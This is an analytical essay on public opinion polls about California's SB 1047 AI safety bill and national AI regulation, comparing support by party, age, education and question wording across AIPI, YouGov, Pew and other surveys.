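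Another question asked voters which of the underlying worries concerned them more. Fifty-four percent were more worried about bad actors misusing AI, and 31 percent about power concentrating in big technology companies and closed models. That was disappointing for Ball's side, since the danger of concentrated power was the main objection in the first question. It may also have been a poor argument for persuading voters. Bold Decision's respondents heard about lost jobs, which most people find easier to grasp than the economics of open-source software, and the joint poll did not test the safety case against the jobs argument.

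Ball seems to have accepted that the public was receptive to regulation. In an essay after the veto, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Ball warned AI safety advocates against joining a broad coalition hostile to AI. Ball thought such an alliance might be "the path of least resistance", given public sentiment and politicians' eagerness to regulate. Ball preferred to split SB 1047 into smaller proposals, such as audits or whistleblower protections, and look for agreement on those.

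### How far the wording moved support

When the question included both sides' arguments, support ranged from 59 to 70 percent. Support was 77 percent when the description gave only the case for the bill, and 28 percent when it gave only the case against. Results also varied among Latino voters, whose support was 60 percent in AIPI's July poll, 75 percent in the Latino Community Foundation's and 83 percent after David Binder Research's second description, although the three polls recruited their samples differently.

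Among people who gave an opinion, support for the bill was nearly constant, at 75 percent in July, 72 percent in early August and 71 percent in September. The small decline could easily be chance. Lovely wrote that support in the statewide polls rose over time, and in AIPI's own surveys it rose from 59 percent of all respondents in July to 65 and then 70 percent in August. It was 62 percent in the joint poll. But much of the first increase came from a fall in the share of people who were not sure, from 22 percent to about 10, and opposition rose too.

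The USC poll is the best check on the campaign polls, since the universities had no stake in the result. It found 57 percent in favor and 15 percent opposed, which leaves 28 percent without a view. The release describes SB 1047 only as requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures, and gives no breakdown by party. Support was 5 points lower than in the joint poll, but opposition was 10 points lower, so the bill's lead was larger. It is hard to explain the difference without the exact question. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that the supporters' pollsters invented the majority for SB 1047.

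### Why the party gap changed

Democrats were more favorable than Republicans in every California poll that published party figures. The gap was 9 points in David Binder Research's poll, 27 in AIPI's July poll, 15 in its August poll and 15 in the joint poll. It almost disappeared when Colson and Ball named the two sides.

The arguments against the bill probably explain some of the wider party gap. Nearly everyone dislikes the idea of AI helping to make biological weapons, and respondents to David Binder Research's May poll heard about little else. Red tape and companies leaving the state are familiar Republican complaints about California, so mentioning them should reduce Republican support more than Democratic support. Across AIPI's July and August polls and the joint poll, Republican support averaged 22 points lower than in May, and Democratic support 12 points lower. The party gap in the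 three polls combined was about 18 points (±6), which is 9 points wider than in May. The margin of error on that 9-point difference is also about 9 points, so this explanation is plausible but the evidence for it is only moderate.

The particular objections AIPI used in July do not seem to explain that poll's gap. The July question mentioned red tape, while the joint poll mentioned concentrated corporate power, which worries many Democrats too. But the early August poll seems to have used the July arguments, and its gap was no larger than the joint poll's. Chance is enough to explain the change from July to August. The 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, because each poll had perhaps 270 Republicans and AIPI's weighting made the effective sample smaller.

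Between AIPI's polls of July 9 and August 5, the share of people who agreed more with the supporters' arguments than the opponents' rose from 57 to 70 percent, and among Republicans from 42 to 64. Chance does not explain this rise well, and opinion on an obscure bill rarely moves that fast. A more likely cause is a change in how AIPI recruited or screened people, or in what they read before this question. Either way, the July poll's 27-point gap is weak evidence that California Republicans were especially hostile to the bill that month.

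"Not sure" answers do not explain the large gap between the parties in the July poll, when 19 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans were undecided. Leaving them out widens the gap to 31 points, with 88 percent of the remaining Democrats and 57 percent of the remaining Republicans supporting the bill. Undecided voters did affect how partisan the bill looked, though. Because so many Republicans were undecided, the 44 percent who supported the bill, the lowest Republican share in these polls, still outnumbered the 33 percent who opposed it.

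The narrowing of the party gap to 3 points in the joint poll looks real, since the same Democrats and Republicans had been 15 points apart on the two earlier questions. With undecided respondents excluded, the gap still narrows, from 15 points on the second question to 6 on the third. The people named on each side did not divide by party. Pelosi and Breed, both Democrats, were critics, while Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump in July, was a supporter.

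Compared with the second question, agreement with the bill's side fell by 11 points among Democrats but rose by one point among Republicans. If Musk's name won over any Republicans, the names of the unions, the Los Angeles Times and the Democratic legislature may have put off as many. When Colson and Ball added the names, they also changed the arguments, and critics now warned about burdensome regulation, vague language and harm to startups. Some Democrats may have been responding to those arguments, and the poll cannot separate their effect from that of Pelosi's name.

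AIPI's July poll is a better test of the effect of naming Newsom than YouGov's national poll, which named him and dropped the "not sure" option at the same time. AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, then whether Newsom should sign it if it passed, and offered "not sure" both times. Among Democrats, 56 percent wanted legislators to vote yes and 66 percent wanted Newsom to sign. Among Republicans, the figures were 39 and 38 percent. The party gap therefore grew from 17 to 28 points within one sample, almost entirely because more Democrats gave a favorable answer. This is useful evidence that the name alone can widen the gap, but the questions also differed in other ways, and some Democrats may have thought that a governor should sign what the legislature passes.

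In the July poll, 59 percent of respondents supported the bill, but only 47 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it. When AIPI asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure", 76 percent of Republicans chose "just right" or "not aggressive enough". A campaign could have cited 38, 44 or 76 percent as the Republican figure from the same interviews.

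### Age and education in the July poll

The age gap was even less stable. In the AI Policy Institute's July crosstabs, 60 percent of people aged 18 to 44 supported SB 1047, compared with 59 percent of those 65 and over. When the same respondents later reread the same arguments and said which they agreed with more, 63 percent of the younger group and 51 percent of the oldest sided with the bill's supporters. The oldest group was, however, slightly more likely to say Newsom should sign the bill, by 53 percent to 50.

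Part of the reason is that older people were more willing to take a position. On Newsom's decision, 39 percent of people under 45 were not sure, compared with 26 percent of people 65 and over. Older people were more likely to want him to sign the bill, and also more likely to want a veto (22 percent to 10 percent).

If about two-fifths of the sample were under 45 and one-fifth were 65 or over, the margin of error on the age gap in support is about 14 points. The July poll gives no evidence that young Californians supported the bill more than older ones, but it is too small to rule this out. It is also too imprecise to contradict the national YouGov poll, which found a gap of about 10 points between the same two age groups.

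Among college graduates, 63 percent supported the bill, compared with 56 percent of people without a degree. YouGov's poll also found more support among graduates, though the difference here could be due to chance. The crosstabs have no figures for income. The AI Policy Institute promoted the finding that 64 percent of people who work in technology supported the bill. That was 6 points more than among everyone else, but the number of technology workers polled must have been small.

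### State law or federal law

The results of the Bold Decision poll and the joint poll also seem to conflict on whether California should regulate AI at all. Bold Decision asked which level of government could best address policies for the safe and responsible development of AI. The federal level won by 51 percent to 25, with 24 percent unsure. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent thought that only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws that deterred innovation.

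The answers are easier to reconcile than the support figures, because the questions were about different choices. Someone can prefer a federal law and still want California to act when there isn't one. Bold Decision's question didn't let such people express the second view, so they would probably have chosen the federal level. Colson and Ball included Congress's inaction in their question, so the same people could choose California. Question order may also have mattered. In Rosenblatt's memo, the federal question comes directly after the one about state bureaucrats and companies leaving California, which was not a neutral lead-in to a choice between federal and state regulation.

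AIPI's July poll included a third choice, between having California lead on regulation because it is a center of innovation and having it avoid "harsh regulations" that could drive companies away. Californians chose leadership by 57 percent to 16. Support for leadership was 71 percent among Democrats and 38 percent among Republicans, a 33-point gap that was larger than the gap on the bill itself. Among Republicans, 29 percent chose to avoid harsh rules and 32 percent were not sure. Republican doubts in that poll may have been as much about California taking the lead as about safety rules for AI.

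## Which parts of the bill divided voters

In the July 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute also asked Californians about each of eight parts of SB 1047. The order of support was much the same across every party, age group and education level, with five duties on AI developers getting more support than the other three provisions. Those three would have made cloud companies check on their customers, set up a public computing platform and created a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The size of the gap in support varied by group and was largest among Republicans asked about the regulator.

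| Support (%) | All | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | 18–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures against hazardous capabilities | 74 | 83 | 66 | 66 | 69 | 76 | 82 | 83 | 69 |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 73 | 83 | 61 | 66 | 67 | 76 | 79 | 83 | 67 |
| Emergency shutdown | 73 | 79 | 67 | 70 | 66 | 78 | 80 | 81 | 69 |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | 70 | 80 | 60 | 63 | 65 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 68 |
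| Testing for catastrophic harm | 67 | 75 | 59 | 59 | 62 | 69 | 71 | 76 | 61 |
| Tracking of cloud customers | 59 | 70 | 47 | 49 | 56 | 59 | 64 | 68 | 53 |
| Public computing platform | 54 | 64 | 43 | 46 | 51 | 55 | 57 | 63 | 48 |
| Frontier Model Division | 53 | 68 | 43 | 36 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 60 | 50 |

These figures come from AIPI's crosstabs, and most are higher than the 59 percent who supported the bill as a whole. Respondents had read arguments for and against the whole bill, but AIPI then described each provision in a single sentence, without mentioning costs or objections. Two of the items also overlap because both include testing.

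Some of the poll's descriptions were broader than the bill itself. AIPI asked about holding developers liable for catastrophic harms their models caused, while the bill as amended on July 3 set penalties for violating its requirements. The cloud provision applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. AIPI did not ask about the bill's provisions on outside audits, incident reports or whistleblower protection.

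The levels of support are less reliable than the differences between groups. In early August, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 80 to 83 percent support for provisions on safety measures, cybersecurity, shutdown and liability. Each figure was 9 or 10 points higher than in July, another sign that AIPI's sample or screening had changed between the two polls.

### Duties on developers and a new regulator

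The party gap was 9 points on emergency shutdown, 16 or 17 on the other four duties, 18 on the computing platform, 21 on tracking cloud customers and 32 on the Frontier Model Division. If the sample had the same party makeup as California's electorate, each gap has a margin of error of 11 or 12 points. The gap on shutdown could therefore be due to chance, but the others are probably real.

The gap on the division was also 17 points wider than the average gap for the five duties. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its margin of error would be about 13 points if people's answers to the different items were unrelated, and it is smaller in practice because people who like one provision tend to like others.

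Many people were not sure, especially about the three less popular provisions. The next table compares the gaps in support among all respondents with the gaps among those who gave an opinion. For example, 36 percent of Republicans supported the division and 23 percent opposed it, so support was 61 percent among Republicans with an opinion. Among Democrats with an opinion, it was 94 percent. The education gap is support among graduates minus support among people without a degree.

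| Gap in points: all respondents → those with an opinion | Not sure (%) | Party | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | 20 | 17 → 11 | −13 → −3 | 14 → 1 |
| Cybersecurity, testing and risk management | 18 | 17 → 10 | −12 → −6 | 16 → 5 |
| Emergency shutdown | 20 | 9 → 7 | −14 → −8 | 12 → 3 |
| Liability | 20 | 17 → 12 | −8 → −6 | 6 → 0 |
| Testing | 22 | 16 → 7 | −9 → −7 | 15 → 8 |
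| Tracking of cloud customers | 31 | 21 → 19 | −8 → −5 | 15 → 2 |
| Public computing platform | 35 | 18 → 16 | −6 → −11 | 15 → 1 |
| Frontier Model Division | 34 | 32 → 33 | −7 → −1 | 10 → 0 |

Leaving out undecided respondents narrows the party gap on every duty but not on the division, so Republicans' doubts about the division went beyond unfamiliarity with its name. This calculation assumes that undecided people would have split like the rest of their party, which may overstate Republican support. In the national YouGov poll, most undecided Republicans seem to have sided with opponents when they had to choose.

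These results may mean that Republicans accept duties on companies but object to new agencies. Comparing Republicans with independents gives this reading some support. Republicans were the least favorable group only on the division, where they were 7 points below independents, though a difference that small could be chance. On the other seven provisions, independents were no more favorable than Republicans, and often slightly less.

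An earlier national survey shows a similar pattern. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports forced-choice questions that the polling firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans supported a federal agency to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. The gap was only 7 points on regulating big technology companies as public utilities, which 73 percent of Republicans favored. It was 4 points on breaking up the big AI companies, which 67 percent of Republicans favored even though it is a far harsher step than making a company test its products.

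However, the agency question was a single sentence, while the other two first raised the problem of a few companies dominating AI. Republican resentment of big technology companies could explain the answers to those two questions, even if Republicans don't particularly dislike agencies.

Two other questions in the survey, both about a team of AI experts inside the federal government, provide a better test. When SSRS simply described the team, 65 percent of Republicans and 86 percent of Democrats supported it. SSRS then presented an argument against the team, that government is "too big and bloated," and one for it, that private contractors are expensive and self-serving. Republican support fell to 44 percent, while Democratic support fell only to 82 percent. Republicans were evidently more sensitive to an argument about the size of government, even when they also heard a counterargument.

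But the same survey also contains evidence that Republicans did not object to new public bodies in general. When asked to choose between a public computing hub for researchers and paying big technology companies for access, 79 percent of Republicans and 84 percent of Democrats chose the public hub. In AIPI's July poll, the party gap on the public computing platform was about the same as on most of the duties. If Republicans had objected to all such bodies, the platform should have divided the parties much more. Any objection must have been narrower, to bodies that supervise companies rather than ones that offer a service.

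The requirement to track cloud customers fits neither category well. It was a duty on companies, but it divided the parties more than the duties on developers did, particularly among people with an opinion. It would have made cloud providers monitor other companies' work. The California Assembly's analysis described it as a "know your customer" requirement that included the ability to shut down a customer's training run. Republicans may have disliked the surveillance as much as they disliked the regulator.

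In AIPI's poll, more Republicans supported the division than opposed it, and 41 percent were not sure. In the joint poll that September, most Republicans supported the bill even though the question mentioned a new state regulator.

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that a proposal for a new federal AI agency divided Democrats and Republicans about as much as one for testing AI programs before release. In February 2024 they briefed 3,610 registered voters and had them read arguments for and against each proposal. The agency had the support of 81 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. Testing had the support of 88 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans, a gap of 12 points.

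However, SB 1047 left testing to the developers, whereas the government or a third party it had approved would have run the tests Kull and colleagues described. A program that failed those tests could not have gone into general use. Republicans wary of regulators would have had reason to dislike both proposals in the 2024 survey, so the equal gaps are only moderate evidence against the agency reading.

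By 2026, support for a federal AI agency was no longer more partisan than support for mandatory safety testing. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports the results of a national poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. The center, a federal office that tests advanced AI models, exists only by executive action. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests had the support of 72 percent of voters in each party.

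A Republican was president by the time AIPI described the federal government's existing work with companies to test their models, and 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats supported government testing. The difference is about the size of the margin of error, but its direction suggests that people consider who will be in charge. In 2024 the Frontier Model Division would have been part of Newsom's administration, and in 2023 a new federal agency would have started under President Biden.

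Party control cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden was also president when Kull and colleagues found a partisan gap of only 13 points in support for a federal agency. The change since 2024 also affected support for mandatory tests. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), from the same research group as Kull's survey, found that 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored them.

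Republicans were probably unenthusiastic about the division in July 2024, but they were reacting to an unfamiliar regulator in a state that Democrats ran, so this is weak evidence of a lasting objection to AI agencies. Their view also mattered less once Wiener had removed the division. Californians in general had not asked for that change. In AIPI's early August poll, 56 percent wanted to keep the division and 16 percent wanted to remove it.

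### Age and the undecided

Older Californians were more favorable than younger ones toward each of the eight provisions, but not toward the bill as a whole, and they were less likely to side with its supporters' arguments. The table gives the figures for ages 18 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 and over, in that order.

| Answer | In favor (%) | Not sure (%) | In favor among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
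| Support the bill | 60, 56, 59 | 22, 21, 23 | 77, 71, 77 |
| Support each provision, average of eight | 61, 68, 70 | 28, 24, 22 | 84, 89, 90 |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 63, 55, 51 | 25, 29, 26 | 84, 77, 69 |
| Newsom should sign | 50, 53, 53 | 39, 33, 26 | 83, 80, 71 |

Undecided people account for part of this pattern. Averaged across provisions, the oldest group was 10 points more favorable than the youngest, but the youngest was also more often unsure. Among people with an opinion, the difference was 6 points. On safety measures, leaving out those who were unsure reduces the difference from 13 points to 3.

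They matter even more on whether Newsom should sign the bill, where the oldest group leads slightly in support among all respondents but trails by 13 points among those with an opinion.

The youngest and oldest groups were almost equally undecided about the arguments, so "not sure" answers do not explain the pattern. The youngest group's 12-point lead on the arguments could be chance. But its change from a 10-point deficit on the provisions to that lead is harder to dismiss, because it is a 22-point change among the same people, with a margin of error of at most about 18 points.

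The oldest group objected more to the bill as a whole than to the duties it placed on developers. About a fifth took the critical side whenever AIPI asked about the whole bill: 18 percent opposed it, 20 percent wanted legislators to vote against it, 21 percent called it too aggressive, 22 percent wanted a veto and 23 percent agreed more with the opponents. But no more than 9 percent opposed any one of the five duties. So for each duty, at least half of the older people who opposed SB 1047 did not oppose that duty. They may have accepted the warning about red tape and companies leaving California, or distrusted the legislature to write such a law well.

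Party explains little of the difference between older and younger voters. According to the Public Policy Institute of California, 60 percent of the state's Republican likely voters in 2024 were 55 or older, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. A rough calculation from those figures and the party results in AIPI's poll suggests that party accounts for about 2 points of the 12-point difference between the oldest and youngest groups in wanting a veto. Party can't explain the age differences on the bill's eight provisions, because Republicans were less favorable than Democrats to all of them, and the larger share of Republicans among older people should therefore have lowered their support.

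Careless answers could explain some of the younger group's weaker support for the provisions. People who click at random divide evenly among "support", "oppose" and "not sure", which lowers measured support for any popular provision. Mercer notes that such respondents often claim to be Hispanic as well as young, and that errors for the two groups in a 2023 Pew study were nearly twice as large as for the general population. In AIPI's July poll, 22 percent of Latino respondents opposed testing for catastrophic harm, compared with 7 percent of white respondents, a gap consistent with careless answering.

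AIPI weighted the sample for "survey engagement", which may have reduced the effect of random clicking. It did not weight by age, so the panels determined how many older people were in the sample. Random clicking cannot explain why younger people agreed more with the bill's supporters, since it would have lowered their agreement too.

AIPI's national poll of June 2026 had a much wider age gap. The bill requiring safety tests was supported by 46 percent of people aged 18 to 34 and 83 percent of those 65 and over. Most of the gap came from opposition rather than indecision, as 32 percent of the youngest group opposed the bill, compared with 4 percent of the oldest. Older voters supported the bill even though the question included opponents' arguments about innovation and government control. The July 2024 result on the arguments may therefore reflect a response to that particular bill, or partly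 chance, more than a general trait of older voters.

### Education and income

Graduates supported every provision more than other Californians did, by 13 points on average. Six of the eight gaps exceed their margins of error, which are 9 to 11 points. The exceptions are the gaps on liability and the Frontier Model Division.

Most of the gap in support between graduates and people without a degree arises because those without a degree were less likely to have an opinion. On the average provision, 29 percent of them were not sure, compared with 18 percent of graduates, and the two groups were about equally likely to be opposed. The average gap in support is 13 points among all respondents but about 3 points among those with an opinion. Testing is the main exception, with a gap of 8 points among those with an opinion. This matters for a campaign because undecided people are easier to win over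 than opponents.

The crosstabs lack income figures, and education is a poor substitute because in California it relates to party differently than income does. PPIC found that Democratic likely voters were more likely than Republican ones to be college graduates (44 percent to 32 percent) but less likely to have household incomes of $80,000 or more (57 percent to 64 percent).

The Frontier Model Division divided the parties most. If party alone determined people's views of it, graduates would be about 2 points more favorable than people without a degree, but people with incomes of $80,000 or more would be about 1 point less favorable than those with lower incomes. Both differences are small. A household's income also depends on how many of its members work and how far along they are in their careers, so a retired graduate can have a low income and a pair of electricians a high one.

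### Technology workers

Other supporters of SB 1047 promoted AIPI's results for tech workers. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) quotes the group's director, Anthony Aguirre, on how united voters were, "including tech workers". In the crosstabs, 71 percent of tech workers supported the Frontier Model Division, compared with 51 percent of everyone else, but 60 percent supported testing for catastrophic harm, compared with 68 percent of everyone else. It is hard to see why tech workers would want a regulator more than other people do, but safety tests less.

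AIPI did not publish how many technology workers it surveyed, but they must have made up about a tenth of the sample, or roughly 100 people, for the figures of 71 and 51 percent to average out to the published total of 53. A figure based on so few people has a margin of error of about 16 points. Some of them may not have worked in technology. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

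The AI Policy Institute's press release puts support for testing at 73 percent overall and 70 percent among technology workers, but the crosstabs put it at 67 and 60 percent. The release's figures for testing match the crosstabs' row on emergency shutdown, and the 60 percent it gives for technology workers' support for liability matches the row on testing. These figures were probably copied from the wrong rows.

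## National polls by campaign groups: federal rules, China and candidates

Campaign groups also polled voters nationwide in 2023 and 2024, asking about federal AI rules, competition with China and President Biden's executive order on AI. AIPI ran most of these polls and asked about many policies, so its results are useful for comparing party gaps across issues, but they are less reliable as a measure of overall support.

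Nearly all the groups that published national polls favored regulation. No known national poll from those two years was sponsored by the AI industry, though companies may have run private ones. The closest equivalent is Bold Decision's California survey. Voters' reactions to the industry's best arguments are therefore poorly documented.

### The first polls, in 2023

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, commissioned one of the earliest polls. Change Research questioned 1,208 registered voters online from April 28 to May 2, 2023. The Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) reports that 54 percent wanted Congress to take "swift action to regulate AI", 15 percent thought regulation would stifle innovation, and 31 percent were not sure. Support was nearly identical among Republicans and Democrats, according to Gizmodo's *Americans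 Are Ready for AI Regulation, Poll Finds*. But the pro-regulation option promised privacy, fairness, safety and "maximum benefit to society with minimal risks", which few people would turn down.

Change Research also asked whether Congress or technology companies should be the driving force behind AI policy. The Tech Oversight Project's *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) reported that respondents favored Congress by 41 percent to 20 percent. The ratio in the title is correct but leaves out the 39 percent who had no view.

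The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) introduced itself that August with a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, conducted from July 18 to 21. According to its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Similar shares of Democrats (75 percent) and Republicans (78 percent) thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but the parties differed more on regulation. Voters as a whole supported a federal agency to regulate AI by 56 percent to 14, or four to one, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Among Republicans, the ratio was about two to one.

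The majority for slowing down depended heavily on which answers people were offered. In an overview of polls from the period, AI Impacts cites a survey by the firm Public First that included the option of continuing at the same pace. Thirty-nine percent chose that option, 33 percent chose to slow down and 11 percent chose to accelerate.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of May 3, 2024, which polled 1,053 people, shows that the answers a poll offers can change the party gap as well as the total. When the only choices were faster or slower AI progress, 82 percent of Democrats and 90 percent of Republicans chose slower, a gap of 8 points (±8). When asked whether it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 43 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans agreed, a gap of 33 points (±11). Many Democrats wanted slower progress but did not agree that stopping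 or significantly slowing it would be good.

Republicans in that poll were also much more likely than Democrats to say they felt afraid of AI (71 percent to 46), but less likely to call regulating it extremely or somewhat important (68 percent to 80).

These figures need some caution because the poll's published margin of 4.9 points implies that the sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 400 people, or perhaps 140 from each party. The party gap on concern about AI has also reversed in AIPI's polls since then. In May 2024, 53 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The figures were 48 and 53 percent in January 2025, and by June 2026 they were 61 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. The shift is too large to be chance, although an unusual group of Republicans in the May 2024 sample may have exaggerated it.

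### Mandatory safety rules

In May 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for federal AI policy that called for $32 billion a year in research spending. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,481 voters from June 1 to 5 on the roadmap's priorities and several possible laws. The next table shows the party figures from AIPI's *New Poll*. The margins of error on the party gaps, here and below, allow for AIPI's weighting. They assume that each party made up 35 percent of the sample, except in the June 2026 poll, which reports the size of each party group.

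| Proposal, June 2024 | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art security to prevent theft of models | 84 | 84 | 0 ± 9 |
| Safety testing of powerful systems, as a priority | 69 | 63 | 6 ± 11 |
| Protection for employees who reveal safety problems | 75 | 68 | 7 ± 11 |
| Mandatory safety measures and government certification | 84 | 76 | 8 ± 10 |
| Privacy protections when AI is used | 78 | 65 | 13 ± 11 |
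| Disclosure of AI in broadcast political ads | 73 | 53 | 20 ± 11 |
| Rules against AI misinformation | 80 | 59 | 21 ± 11 |

The parties differed most on misinformation and political advertising, which they were already fighting over before AI became an issue. The gaps on security, testing, whistleblowers and certification were small enough to be due to chance. A poll that combined all of these proposals under "AI regulation" would make opinion on rules for frontier models look more partisan than it was.

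AIPI's main result was that 80 percent preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, while 24 percent supported letting companies regulate themselves. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot be shares of a single choice. They probably come from separate comparisons between the four approaches AIPI says it presented.

*AIPI Toplines* (2025) gives the wording of an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,228 people, conducted from January 19 to 21, 2025, that compared safety mandates separately with no regulation and with a temporary ban on building larger systems. "Safety mandates" meant required safety and security measures and a government oversight board that would have to certify a model before release. "No regulation" left all legal responsibility with users. Respondents preferred mandates to no regulation by 73 percent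 to 7, with 74 percent support among both Republicans and Democrats. They preferred mandates to a ban by 58 percent to 20, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the ban (25 percent to 16).

Respondents showed no party gap on mandates, but the same people divided by party over the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that wrote voluntary standards. Sixty-three percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans supported giving it a permanent basis in law, a gap of 15 points (±8). Republicans were more willing to accept a board that could block a product than an institute without that power, which makes it less likely that they object to regulators in general.

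AIPI's description of the institute may be part of the reason. It mentioned the institute's work with "diverse communities" and said the law would keep the institute in place regardless of administration. Donald Trump took office on the second day of interviewing, so Republicans had an obvious reason not to want to limit the new president's choices. By June 2026, support for writing the institute's successor into law no longer differed by party.

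Choosing between mandates and no regulation is also easy for voters. Companies and many politicians who oppose mandates propose voluntary commitments, and few argue that developers should have no responsibility at all. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports both comparisons from its June 2026 poll. Voters chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, but required government review over voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. The second result, still a large majority, better measures opinion on the actual dispute.

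### Age and income in AIPI's polls

AIPI's 2024 releases gave few figures by age, but these generally show that older voters favored regulation more than average. In January 2024, 87 percent of people 65 and over thought the government should do more to regulate AI, compared with 77 percent of all voters. In the June 2024 poll, their support was 7 points above average for misinformation rules but only 2 points above average for securing models.

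The difference between age groups was much larger in June 2026, when 73 percent of the oldest group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of people aged 18 to 34. Only half of the younger group preferred required review to voluntary review.

This is the opposite of the pattern in the national YouGov poll on SB 1047, where support fell with age. It also conflicts with a December 2025 Fox News survey of registered voters (Balara, 2025). Eight in ten voters in that survey preferred careful development to rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. Voters under 30 were more likely than others to want a slower pace, and those 65 and over were more likely to want rapid advancement. Older people may both worry more about AI and care more about competition with China. Careless answers from respondents who said they were young may also contribute to the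 conflict.

AIPI's June 2026 crosstabs break results down by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age, but not income. AIPI's national polls therefore cannot confirm or contradict the small income gap in YouGov's SB 1047 poll.

### China as a reason for rules and a reason for speed

AIPI asked several times whether to stop American companies from exporting powerful AI to China and other potential adversaries. It used identical wording in May 2024 and January 2025, and included arguments from both sides in the question. Supporters warned that adversaries and terrorists could use the models. Opponents said a ban would threaten innovation, favor large companies and be hard to enforce without harming open-source AI. TIME reported a similar question from a late June 2024 poll of 1,040 people. The June 2026 question was about export controls on both AI software and hardware.

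| Support for restricting AI exports to adversaries | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | 60 | 76 | −16 ± 11 |
| Late June 2024 | 59 | 73 | −14 ± 8 |
| January 19–21, 2025 | 62 | 66 | −4 ± 8 |
| June 10–11, 2026 | 61 | 72 | −11 ± 9 |

Republicans were more favorable in all four polls. The combined gap is about −11 points (±4), and the narrower gap in January 2025 could be due to chance. Both this pattern and Republican support for breaking up the big AI companies are hard to explain if Republicans simply dislike regulating business.

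The partisan divide was wider still on related questions in the May 2024 poll. Seventy-six percent of Republicans wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. Seventy-four percent of Republicans opposed making powerful models open source, compared with 48 percent of Democrats. Much of the difference on cloud access reflected uncertainty among Democrats, 38 percent of whom did not know, while only 12 percent wanted access to continue.

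Competition with China is the industry's main argument against domestic rules. In the late June poll, AIPI asked voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose caution. The wording made caution easier for Republicans to choose, because AIPI described it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A respondent worried about China could choose it for that reason alone.

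Voters also preferred, by 50 percent to 23 percent, that the US use its lead to stop anyone from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, rather than race to gain a decisive advantage over China. Colson told TIME that people saw stopping AI as unrealistic and giving industry free rein as risky, and wanted "some third way". His interpretation fits the answers, although AIPI's questions had described that option favorably.

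In July AIPI asked about the conflict more directly. It asked whether Trump, in a second term, should give priority to keeping the country ahead of China on AI or to keeping Americans safe from AI. Robertson (2024) reported in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, for Politico, that safety led by 15 points among nearly 1,000 respondents. Forty-eight percent of both Trump and Biden voters chose safety. This is better evidence of agreement than the June question, because AIPI did not describe safety as a way of resisting China.

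America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats favored limiting rapid AI development. It also found that the prospect of China becoming the world leader could soften that support, though still only a minority favored rapid development.

By 2026 the parties no longer seemed to agree on how much AI leadership mattered. In June, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center (2026) that being the AI leader was important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll from that September, which found Americans split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump voters in particular gave priority to keeping the lead. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the size of the change since 2024 is uncertain.

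### Biden's order and Trump's accord

Soon after Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,132 registered voters and found 69 percent in favor of the order and 15 percent opposed. AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports support of 64 percent among Republicans and 65 percent among independents. It omits the Democratic figure, but the total implies about 76 percent, roughly 12 points higher than among Republicans.

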